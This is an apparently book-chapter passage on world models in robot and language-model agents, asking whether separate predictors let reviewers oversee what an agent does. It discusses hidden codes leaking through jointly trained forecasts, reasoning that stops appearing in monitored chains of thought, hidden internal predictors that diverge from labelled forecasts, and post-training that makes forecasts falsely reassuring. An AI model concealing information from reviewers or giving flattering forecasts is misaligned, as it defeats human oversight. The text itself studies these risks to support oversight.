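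Here, the prediction of a broken vase leads the robot straight into the short corridor instead of counting against that route. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports a similar result from a test where a robot had to arrange blocks. The policy correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, and the robot put them in that order.

A planner would use the same probabilities differently. With the owner's penalty of 6 for breaking the vase, it would take the long corridor every time. It can get the forecast it needs from the world-action model's own two factors:

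p(broken | short) = p(broken) × p(short | broken) / p(short) = 0.21 × 1 / 0.70 = 0.30

A perfect world-action model therefore contains an action-conditioned predictor, but it normally acts without comparing the forecasts for different actions. The future predictor alone isn't enough, because its forecast of 0.21 is wrong for both corridors. Yu proves that any predictor that doesn't take the action as an input will make this kind of error when actions have different effects.

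The equality with direct imitation depends on strong assumptions:

- Both policies learn from the same recordings and receive the same information at run time.
- Their networks can represent the true probabilities, and training finds them exactly, as if the data were unlimited.
- The world-action model draws futures according to their probabilities. If it always chose the likeliest future, an intact vase, the robot would take the short corridor 62% of the time instead of 70%.

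Real systems violate all of these to some degree. Small errors also accumulate. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 1% at each step, their behaviour over 50 steps can differ by up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Yu's result is therefore compatible with the large gap that Kapoor and colleagues measured on DROID. A network with limited data may learn the drivers' behaviour much better through predicted video, especially after training on internet video. In Yu's analysis, such gains are improvements in imitation and do not by themselves show that the robot has weighed the consequences of its actions.

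Some designers add back the step of comparing candidate actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes τ0, which can generate video and actions together and can also simulate several candidate actions. *Agentic Robotics* covers EmbodiedSkills, which ranks candidates from a frozen policy by their predicted outcomes and by how much independently trained world-action models disagree about them.

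### Observing an action and choosing it

Comparing forecasts for different actions works only if the forecasts describe what the actions cause. P(Y | A) is the probability of outcome Y in recordings where someone took action A. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y if the robot takes A regardless of the reasons people usually have for taking it. The two can differ when those reasons also affect the outcome.

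Suppose on half of all days the vase stands at the edge of the table, where a robot passing through the short corridor breaks it with probability 0.6. On the other days it stands against the wall and never breaks. The drivers know which kind of day it is, and they take the short corridor on 90% of the safe days and 10% of the risky ones. The robot's camera doesn't show where the vase is.

Only one in ten recorded trips through the short corridor took place on a risky day, so p(broken | short) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A robot that chooses the short corridor without knowing about the vase will do so on a risky day half the time, so P(broken | do(short)) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The table shows how this difference changes the choice once the owner adds the penalty.

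| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage in the recordings | 0.06 | 0 |
| Breakage when the robot chooses | 0.30 | 0 |
| Value calculated from the recordings | 7.82 | 6.63 |
| True value when the robot chooses | 6.52 | 6.63 |

A planner with a perfect model of the recordings would take the short corridor, and it would break the vase five times as often as it had predicted.

More recordings of the same kind would not help. Yu shows this with two imaginary environments. In both, a demonstrator sees a hidden coin and picks action 0 or 1 to match it. In one environment the outcome always equals the action, and in the other it always equals the coin. The recordings are identical because the action and the coin always agree. But if someone sets the action to 1 without looking at the coin, the outcome is 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

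The same problem arises when an action never appears in the recordings. Suppose the demonstrator always takes an action worth 1/2, and the untried alternative is worth either 1 or 0. Any policy chosen from the recordings alone will fall short of the best choice by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases, and an exact imitator will fall short by 1/2 if the alternative is worth 1. Trying the alternative once would show which case holds.

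For P(Y | A) to equal P(Y | do(A)), the recorded history has to include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the recordings have to include every action under consideration. These are requirements on the data, so separating the predictor from the policy doesn't satisfy them. V-JEPA 2-AC also learned from human operators, and a predictor trained like it on the drivers' recordings would forecast 0.06 too. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing predictor avoided the problem because its recordings came from random driving, in which no hidden knowledge could influence the actions.

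A forecast can also mix the effects of the action with changes that would have happened anyway, as *CAG-WAM* (2026) points out. If a passer-by is about to knock over the vase, the predicted video will show it broken whichever corridor the robot takes. Engineers can separate the two only by running the predictor from the same starting point with different actions. A model that outputs one video with one set of actions doesn't do this.

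### Corrupted and reversed futures

Even when the architecture lets the actions depend on the predicted video, the network may have learned to use little of it. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing the predictions inside trained policies.

They first compared pairs of policies in which only one policy could use the predicted video to choose its actions. On LIBERO-Plus, access to the video raised success by 16.14 points in one pair and 14.93 in the other. On RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid performs familiar tasks, it lowered success by 2.33 and 4.00 points. These results agree with Kapoor and colleagues' findings, but the policies were trained separately and may differ in other ways.

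Tang and colleagues therefore altered the predicted future in the two policies with access, one joint and one bidirectional, while the network was generating actions. Each future had an earlier and a later latent slot. In one test, they mixed the content of both slots with fixed noise, at strengths of up to 0.50. In the other, they swapped the two slots. They left the current image unchanged in both tests. The table gives the results at the highest strengths.

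| Change to the predicted future | Tasks | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the content | Familiar and altered | Under 1% | No substantial loss |
| Order reversed | Familiar (RoboCasa-GR1) | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 |
| Order reversed | Altered (LIBERO-Plus) | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 |

The drops in success rate are probably in percentage points. Tang and colleagues write them with a percent sign, but they also write the difference between 79.84% and 77.33% as 2.51%.

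Reversing the predicted future made the robot fail much more often, so the prediction was more than a by-product of training. But the policies depended mainly on the prediction's order over time and tolerated a good deal of damage to its content. This is a problem for the reliance condition, because a reviewer judges a predicted video by its content, which may not be the reason for the action that accompanies it. The reviewer might approve a video in which the robot passes an intact vase, even though the network would have produced nearly the same actions from a video too noisy to show the vase.

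However, noise at half strength may leave much of the original content recognisable, so the experiment shows only that the policies tolerate noise. They may still use what the video depicts. A stronger test would substitute a clear video of a different future, such as one with a broken vase. The familiar and altered tasks also came from different benchmarks with different robots, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference between them.

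Tang and colleagues also compared training objectives, and their results bear on whether designers have a reason to keep a usable predictor. Plain imitation, with no prediction, did best on RoboCasa-GR1. On LIBERO-Plus, learning to generate video as well raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%. Learning to predict the results of given actions, the ability a supervisor would want most, was only marginally better than plain imitation. Su and colleagues found a larger benefit from it in OneWM, so the benefit probably depends on the rest of the design.

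Success also depended on when the objectives were introduced. Training on all of them from the start gave a success rate 4.04 points lower than training on imitation and video generation alone. When Tang and colleagues waited until the last fifth of training to add the two objectives that link actions to outcomes, success reached 83.15%, the best result in that comparison. They suggest that a network that has little data or immature features may satisfy these objectives through shortcuts, such as correlations found only in the recordings.

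They also compared eight ways of encoding images. Encoders that process several frames together did better on the familiar tasks, and those that process each frame alone did better on the altered ones. In a test on held-out DROID recordings, in which no robot carried out the predicted actions, an interleaved model predicted the operators' actions more accurately than one with separate branches (mean squared error of 0.0666 versus 0.0730).

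### Leakage through a trained interface

Even when a forecast drives the robot's actions, it may carry information that a person can't see in it. Researchers have documented this problem in *concept-bottleneck models*, classifiers with a readable middle layer. One network estimates human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second network predicts the species from those estimates alone. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the estimates can encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove this extra information.

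A small example shows how joint training can cause this. Suppose one network reads the delivery robot's instruction and outputs the chance that the vase will break. A second network sees only that number and must choose between the left and right offices. The true chance is 0.3 either way. If the engineers train the networks together, the first can output 0.30 for the left office and 0.31 for the right. The error adds about 0.0002 nats to the first network's loss when the destination is the right office, but knowing the destination can reduce the second network's loss by 0.69 nats. Training will therefore favour encoding the destination in the prediction, and a reviewer will read "about 30%" in both cases.

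Kapoor and colleagues froze the predictor before training the policy, which removes the pressure to create such a code. The policy can still exploit differences that already exist. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that when a policy reads a video network's internal features, an observer may be unable to tell whether it uses information about the future or only features that correlate with the task.

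The analogy with concept bottlenecks is imperfect. In a concept-bottleneck model, the second network receives information about the image only through the concepts. The action branch of a world-action model usually receives the current image and the instruction directly, so it has less need for a hidden code and can also ignore the forecast. But a video can hold far more hidden information than a short list of concepts.

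The noise test provides some evidence against one kind of leakage, a code hidden in faint details of the predicted video. Noise at half strength would probably have destroyed such a code, yet the actions hardly changed. But Tang and colleagues preserved the mean and variance of each channel when they added the noise, so a code in those quantities could have survived, as could one in the order of the slots. Engineers could test for hidden codes more directly by making a new video from only what a person can see in the predicted one, giving it to the action branch, and checking whether the robot still does the same thing.

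## Language models that serve as both predictor and agent

Agents built on language models also predict and act with a single set of weights, but they do both in text. Such an agent might repair software, search the web or handle a customer's order by writing commands or tool calls, and most of its observations are also text. If the agent writes down its predictions, a reviewer can read them without a decoder.

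### From text predictor to agent

Developers train these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. For a document x_1, …, x_T, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Researchers often report exp(loss), called *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

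Some of the documents record people's actions. A terminal log, for instance, alternates between commands and the computer's output. A model that learns to continue such logs learns both factors of the equation in the first section. The probability of the next command, given the history, is a policy that imitates the people who typed the commands. The probability of the output, given the history and the command, is a world model.

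The second stage, *post-training*, turns this imitator into an agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and a learning algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. Many versions subtract a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best possible policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

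where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and p the pretrained model's probability.

Fine-tuning a language model on human ratings can distort its predictions, because its forecasts are also answers that get rated. Suppose the pretrained model is told that the delivery robot took the short corridor, and it assigns probability 0.3 to the continuation "the vase broke" and 0.7 to "the vase survived". If raters prefer good news, the reward might be 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the odds of breakage fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × e⁻² = 0.058, so the forecast drops from 30% to about 5%, although the actual risk hasn't changed. Dreamer uses a stop-gradient to keep the actor's loss out of the predictor, but a single language model has no boundary between predictor and actor where a stop-gradient could go.

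### The trade-off between predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that post-training makes models worse at prediction. It compared two families of pretrained models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by RLHF. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than the pretrained models on nine collections of text, from Wikipedia and BBC news to conversations with chat assistants. They did worse even on the chat data, which resembles what they had learned to produce. The RLHF models still predicted each collection less well after both kinds of model were trained further on it.

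RLHF might have distorted the probabilities but left the ranking of possible words intact. To check, the researchers had Llama 2 models guess the last word of story passages and counted the wrong guesses before the right one.

| Model | Last word correct | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, pretrained | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70 billion parameters, pretrained | 67.6% | 6.18 |
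| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The larger RLHF model predicted the right word almost as often as its pretrained counterpart, but when it was wrong, it tended to rank the right word lower than the pretrained model did. A supervisor who worries about unlikely harms depends on the ranking below the top word.

Li, Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the way RLHF models reuse the same phrases in the same order across their answers to a prompt, which helps them write long answers. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The answers varied, but on average the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for pretrained models. The RLHF model's probabilities were not this high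 on text written by people.

These recurring phrases may work like an outline. If every word has a 0.5% chance of sending an answer off course, a 300-word answer goes off course 78% of the time. A model that concentrates probability on a few familiar phrases is less likely to go off course and can plan around what it will write later. In support of this, a linear decoder could read upcoming tokens from the network's internal state more accurately for an RLHF model's own text than for a pretrained model's.

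Li, Shi and colleagues argue that the trade-off is fundamental because an agent needs to be fairly certain of its own future actions, a predictor has to preserve uncertainty about what anyone might write, and a network of fixed size can't do both perfectly. This explains why the policy narrows. It explains less convincingly why predictions of other people's text must get worse, since a network could in principle make confident predictions about its own text and uncertain ones about everyone else's. The argument depends on limited capacity, and the experiments didn't test whether that was why the models' predictions got worse. They also covered only RLHF, with one training run per model.

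### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have tested narrower kinds of prediction. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the pretrained model predicted these choices better than its post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But across generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even as the pretrained models improved.

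Binz and colleagues found that post-training does more than make models more decisive. Greater decisiveness alone would not change how often a model's likeliest response matches people's choices, but post-training made such matches less frequent. The study also suggests that further training need not harm prediction. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on people's recorded choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks. The training objective seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further, although Centaur was not trained to act as an assistant.

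Post-training also affects *calibration*, the property that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), ordinary pretraining produces good calibration when models answer immediately, even in models with at most a billion parameters, but instruction tuning and preference tuning can break it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to incentives, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. It also describes models that are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it, the bias named in the title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). If this bias extends to plans, an agent's forecasts will be too favourable to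 the plans it proposes.

Agents can also become more capable without improvement in the underlying text predictor. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130 and 140 on a capability index. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that when the pretrained model's perplexity stays the same, open-weight reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models. Testing the predictor before post-training therefore gives little evidence of what the finished agent can do or how well it still predicts.

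### Three ways to couple predictor and agent

A survey of text world models, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| One model plays both roles, according to its prompt | One model to run, and one vocabulary for describing situations | Prediction errors enter the policy's training directly, and the two objectives compete for capacity |
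| A shared backbone has separate adapters or prompts for each role | A shared representation, with separate training signals | Engineers have to balance two losses |
| A separate predictor answers queries from any agent | Engineers can test, improve and reuse it independently | The policy must accept predictions in the predictor's exact format, and small mismatches degrade rollouts unnoticed |

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a larger network, the backbone, for one role, such as predicting or acting. Adapters separate these roles better when engineers freeze the backbone, because errors in acting then change only the acting adapter. If the backbone is still being trained, those errors can also alter the weights that produce the predictions.

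Engineers who train one model for both roles often train it on one objective and then the other, because the two losses interfere. The model first learns to predict the results of its actions, which gives it a warm start for learning to succeed at tasks. The second stage has no prediction loss, so nothing in it requires the model's predictions to stay accurate. Other designers have the model write out the predicted results of several candidate actions before choosing an action. This makes the predictions available when the agent decides, but it lengthens the reasoning and complicates training.

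A separate predictor can still lose information that a supervisor needs. The survey describes BehR, which rewards a predictor when a fixed reference policy is about as likely to take the recorded action given the predicted page as given the real one. This is useful because a predicted shopping page can match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for. But BehR has the same weakness as MuZero's training. If the reference policy ignores a notice that a purchase is non-refundable, the predictor can drop the notice without losing any reward.

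Agents may also ignore a predictor they could query. The survey cites experiments in which some agents queried theirs in fewer than 1% of episodes, far too rarely to meet the reliance condition.

### Qwen-AgentWorld in both roles

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested a language world model both as a separate simulator and as the starting point for an agent. The team trained the model on more than 10 million recordings from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web searches, software repositories and Android phones. Given the history and an action, the model reasons in writing and predicts the next observation. Another language model graded the predictions against the real observations on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest version scored 54.7 before training on prediction and 58.7 after, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at 58.3. All the models did worst on web search, where the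 best score was 37.8.

Qwen-AgentWorld improved other agents when used as a separate simulator. After a smaller Qwen model practised in 4,000 office and coding environments simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld, its score on one benchmark of such tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the score was almost unchanged at 47.8, so the quality of the predictor mattered.

The most successful simulations were deliberately unrealistic. For web-search practice, the team instructed Qwen-AgentWorld to invent fictional worlds and leave complete answers out of the search results. The agent learned to open the pages behind the results, increasing its page requests from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, and scored 50.3 on a test of real searches. An agent that practised with a live search engine reduced its page requests to 1.5 per task and scored 45.6. The instructions made the simulator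 better for training but also biased its output, so a supervisor would have to remove them before using it to forecast how the agent would behave on the real web.

In the second experiment, the same model predicted and acted. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to improve a 35-billion-parameter model's predictions of single observations. This training involved no tool calls and no tasks to complete. The team then tested the model as an agent, without further training.

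| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering information) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

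In the Qwen Team's experiments, learning to predict consequences thus improved action on all seven benchmarks, including three with kinds of task that were absent from the prediction training. This doesn't contradict the earlier results on RLHF, because Li, Shi and colleagues measured how learning to act affects the prediction of arbitrary documents. An agent may lose much of its ability to continue a news article and still get better at predicting what a command will do.

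The team also examined the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench and found that 69.9% of its written predictions about the terminal's next response were correct before the training and 78.3% after. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. The original model predicted that a routing rule would be enough, tried one routing change after another, and ran out of time. The retrained model predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing rules. The model then added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

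The Qwen Team regards these results as direct evidence that better predictions caused the better performance. The results make this plausible, but the accuracy figures cover only turns in which the model wrote an explicit prediction, and the two models may have done so on different turns. Reinforcement learning on prediction could also have improved general reasoning, which would help with both prediction and performance. Engineers could test whether the model relies on its predictions by replacing a written prediction with a different one and seeing whether the next action changes, much as Tang and colleagues reversed the predicted futures inside robot policies.

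### When an extra predictor helps

Giving an agent a predictor can make the agent perform worse. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) examines agents that work through several components, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. A predictor that learns from past orders can be wrong about what happens when the agent itself changes a payment, for the same reason that the drivers' recordings understated the risk to the vase.

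Their method, CausalCompose, looks for cases where an action in one component leads to a change in another, and checks that the direction and delay are consistent across repeated trials. It keeps the links it finds and follows them to predict the effects of a proposed action. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict with the plan, the agent has to revise the action. Song and Cai also calculate how much evidence this takes. With L real links and at least N trials of each,

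P(missing at least one link) ≤ L · exp(−N · q · r)

where q is the lowest probability that a trial includes the relevant action, and r the lowest probability of detecting the response. For 10 links, 20 trials, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the bound is 0.3%. It covers only missed links, however, and a false link could still mislead the agent.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in two simulated customer-service settings.

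| Predictor | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Based on recorded sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Given the true causal links | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The sequence-based predictor lowered success in two of the three settings. Agents that received the true links still did worse than those using CausalCompose. In a separate customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% for an agent that already had the true links. Song and Cai describe most of these comparisons as diagnostic rather than as precise rankings, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Their results suggest that a predictor helps when it has evidence about the effects of actions and the agent receives the predictions in a form it can act on.

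### Predictions in visible reasoning

Many current agents write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can catch an intention to misbehave. The method is imperfect and fragile, the paper adds, and depends on how developers train their models. An agent with no separate predictor can also state its forecasts in its chain of thought. If the delivery robot's agent writes "the short corridor would probably save time, but I might knock over the vase", a reviewer can see both the predicted harm and how the agent weighed it.

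People can read a forecast like this only if the model writes it down, and more capable models need to write down less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take 6 minutes. An agent with that ability could also work out the consequences of a simple action without writing them down.

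Written forecasts can be inaccurate too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. A model rewarded in post-training for pleasing answers may also learn to write reassuring forecasts, as in the vase example.

Developers may also want to shorten the agent's reasoning, because each written prediction takes time and computation, and warm-start training can improve an agent without requiring it to write any. A developer may remove the written predictions if success rates stay the same without them, just as Fast-WAM removed the predicted video. A separate predictor at least leaves a record of each query and answer, but the agent may also have made a prediction that isn't in that record.

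## World models that form inside policies

Policies other than language models may also make predictions that nobody sees. The safety case for separation assumes that the agent's knowledge of consequences is in the labelled predictor, where people can inspect it. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this assumption fails for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out roughly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

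### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers a simplified setting in which the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent sees the full state. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible harm. A broken vase fits the theorem only if the delivery robot can replace it, so the example here assumes that spares are available.

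The policy takes a goal as an input and makes no random choices. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the table, entering the short corridor and leaving the vase intact, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less,

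P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal)

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate is more accurate for agents that can achieve deeper goals. It is less accurate for agents that fail more often, but even at a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound is only about three times as large as for a perfect agent.

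### Reading probabilities from choices

Engineers can recover a probability by giving the agent either-or goals. To estimate how likely the robot is to break the vase in the short corridor, they tell it *either* to turn left first, then drive through the corridor ten times and break the vase at most k times, *or* to turn right first, then drive through ten times and break it more than k times. The robot replaces any broken vase between trips. A capable robot picks the likelier alternative, so its first turn shows which one that is. The engineers need only the policy's first action, so no vase has to be broken.

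They repeat the query with a higher k each time. If the true risk is 0.3, a perfect agent answers as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k breakages | Chance of more than k | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The robot switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10 = 0.30. The published algorithm subtracts a half from k before dividing, which gives 0.25 here and matters less with more trips. With ten trips, the goal has a depth of 21 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.14. With 100 trips, the limit falls to 0.05. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 could switch as early as k = 2, which would give an estimate of 0.20.

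The procedure works less well for rare events. If the vase broke on only 1% of trips, a series of up to 68 trips would more likely than not have no breakages, so the robot would turn left at k = 0 and the estimate would be zero. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited depth or a nonzero failure rate need not learn low-probability transitions, which are often the ones a supervisor most wants to know about.

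### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For instance, if every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

The theorem also does not show how or where the network stores the information, or whether the agent uses it to plan. The probabilities follow from the policy's choices across many goals, and a network could make those choices without any component that resembles a simulator.

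Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered model fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the procedure can work even when its assumptions don't hold. However, each agent already planned with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore tested whether engineers can recover a model from an agent's choices, not whether one forms in an agent trained without an explicit model.

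The demand for competence at every goal is also strict. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect deterministic policy that considers only the current state will fall short of any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. They expect real agents to know some transitions accurately and others poorly, and they developed a filter to find the ones an agent knows accurately. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at transitions that passed the filter. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. But the filter needs an independent estimate of the true transition probabilities, because a wrong model can also fit the agent's behaviour.

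### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have also looked for predictions inside networks that weren't trained to predict. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and was not given a world model or a planner. Its network keeps a set of activations for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move.

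Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes far outperformed similar probes trained on only the visible board, so the network itself had computed much of the prediction.

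Together, the answers for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans guided behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used vectors from untrained probes.

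| Layer changed | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. It is weaker evidence of a full world model, because the probes decode the agent's planned actions and their effects, not the effects of arbitrary actions a person might specify.

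*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came closer to finding such a model. The researchers examined a separately trained network with the same architecture and found that 59 of its 96 channels hold planned moves. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each plan to the square that the next move would reach, so they encode part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When the researchers stopped the 59 channels from carrying information between time steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. They found the same kinds of kernel in four more networks.

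Taufeeque and colleagues also show that a probe can read a plan without giving good control over it. Changing the agent-movement channels directly produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changes based on a probe. They explain that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well because the network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from robotics, using probes on a robot policy that has no explicit model of its environment. The policy's activations predicted the change from one state to the next better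 than the baseline did. Such a probe shows that the information is present, but not that the robot acts on it.

### A second, unlabelled predictor

An agent with a labelled predictor may therefore also have an unlabelled one, and its policy may act on that instead. Suppose the delivery robot's labelled predictor puts the risk in the short corridor at 0.10, while the policy has learned from its own trips that the risk is 0.30. A reviewer sees 0.10 in every rollout, but the robot acts on 0.30. Correcting the labelled predictor would not change what the robot does. A stop-gradient would not prevent the second model from forming either, because it comes from the policy's own training. In this example the policy's hidden estimate makes the robot more cautious, but the policy could equally have learned of a high-reward shortcut that appears in no rollout.

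The danger of a second world model forming inside the policy depends on how much the policy decides by itself. V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy in which one could form. DreamerV3's actor makes every decision, but it works from the predictor's latent state, so it has less need for a model of its own. MuZero lies between them because it has both a policy prior and a search.

The recovery procedure suggests a way to detect a second predictor. Suppose the policy accepts the penalty for breaking the vase as an input. The short route is worth 1.51 more than the long one before any penalty, and the vase is at step 2, so a robot that estimates the risk at b should switch to the long route once the penalty exceeds

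1.51 / (0.95² × b)

The switching point is 16.7 for a risk of 0.10 and 5.6 for a risk of 0.30. If the labelled predictor forecasts 0.10 and the robot switches at 5.6, its choices don't follow from that forecast. This check assumes that the robot pursues the goal it is given and behaves the same way in tests as on real trips. A robot that used the 0.10 forecast but gave breakages three times their stated weight would also switch at 5.6. Attempts to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face the same ambiguity.

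Richens and colleagues see recovered models as an opportunity for oversight, because the models become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The main obstacle is scale. Their small test environment has 2,000 combinations (20 states × 5 actions × 20 outcomes), and each needs its own series of queries. An office building seen through a camera has far too many states to list, so engineers could check only a few outcomes they already worry about.

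### Restricting the policy

Engineers might instead try to keep a second predictor from forming, for example by narrowing the range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that perform well on average and shows that the choice of test tasks determines which internal structure an agent must have. Tasks that never depend on the vase don't require the policy to represent it. Engineers could train the policy only on one-step goals, such as staying clear of the wall, and leave everything else to a planner that uses the labelled predictor. This would slow decisions, and the learned value functions and action proposals that designers add to speed up planning would bring back the problem of a second predictor.

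A world model can also form in an agent with narrow goals. The Sokoban agent learned to plan even though it had only one kind of task. The theorems give conditions under which an agent must have a model, but an agent that doesn't meet them may still find one useful.

Restricting the policy's inputs is less effective than it sounds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery result to policies that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. A blind robot could wander at random until it had driven through the corridor ten times, but to choose its first turn well it would still have to know whether more than k breakages were likely. This requires goals about the real state of the building,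 with no time limit. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, a blind robot can succeed without knowing anything about the vase.

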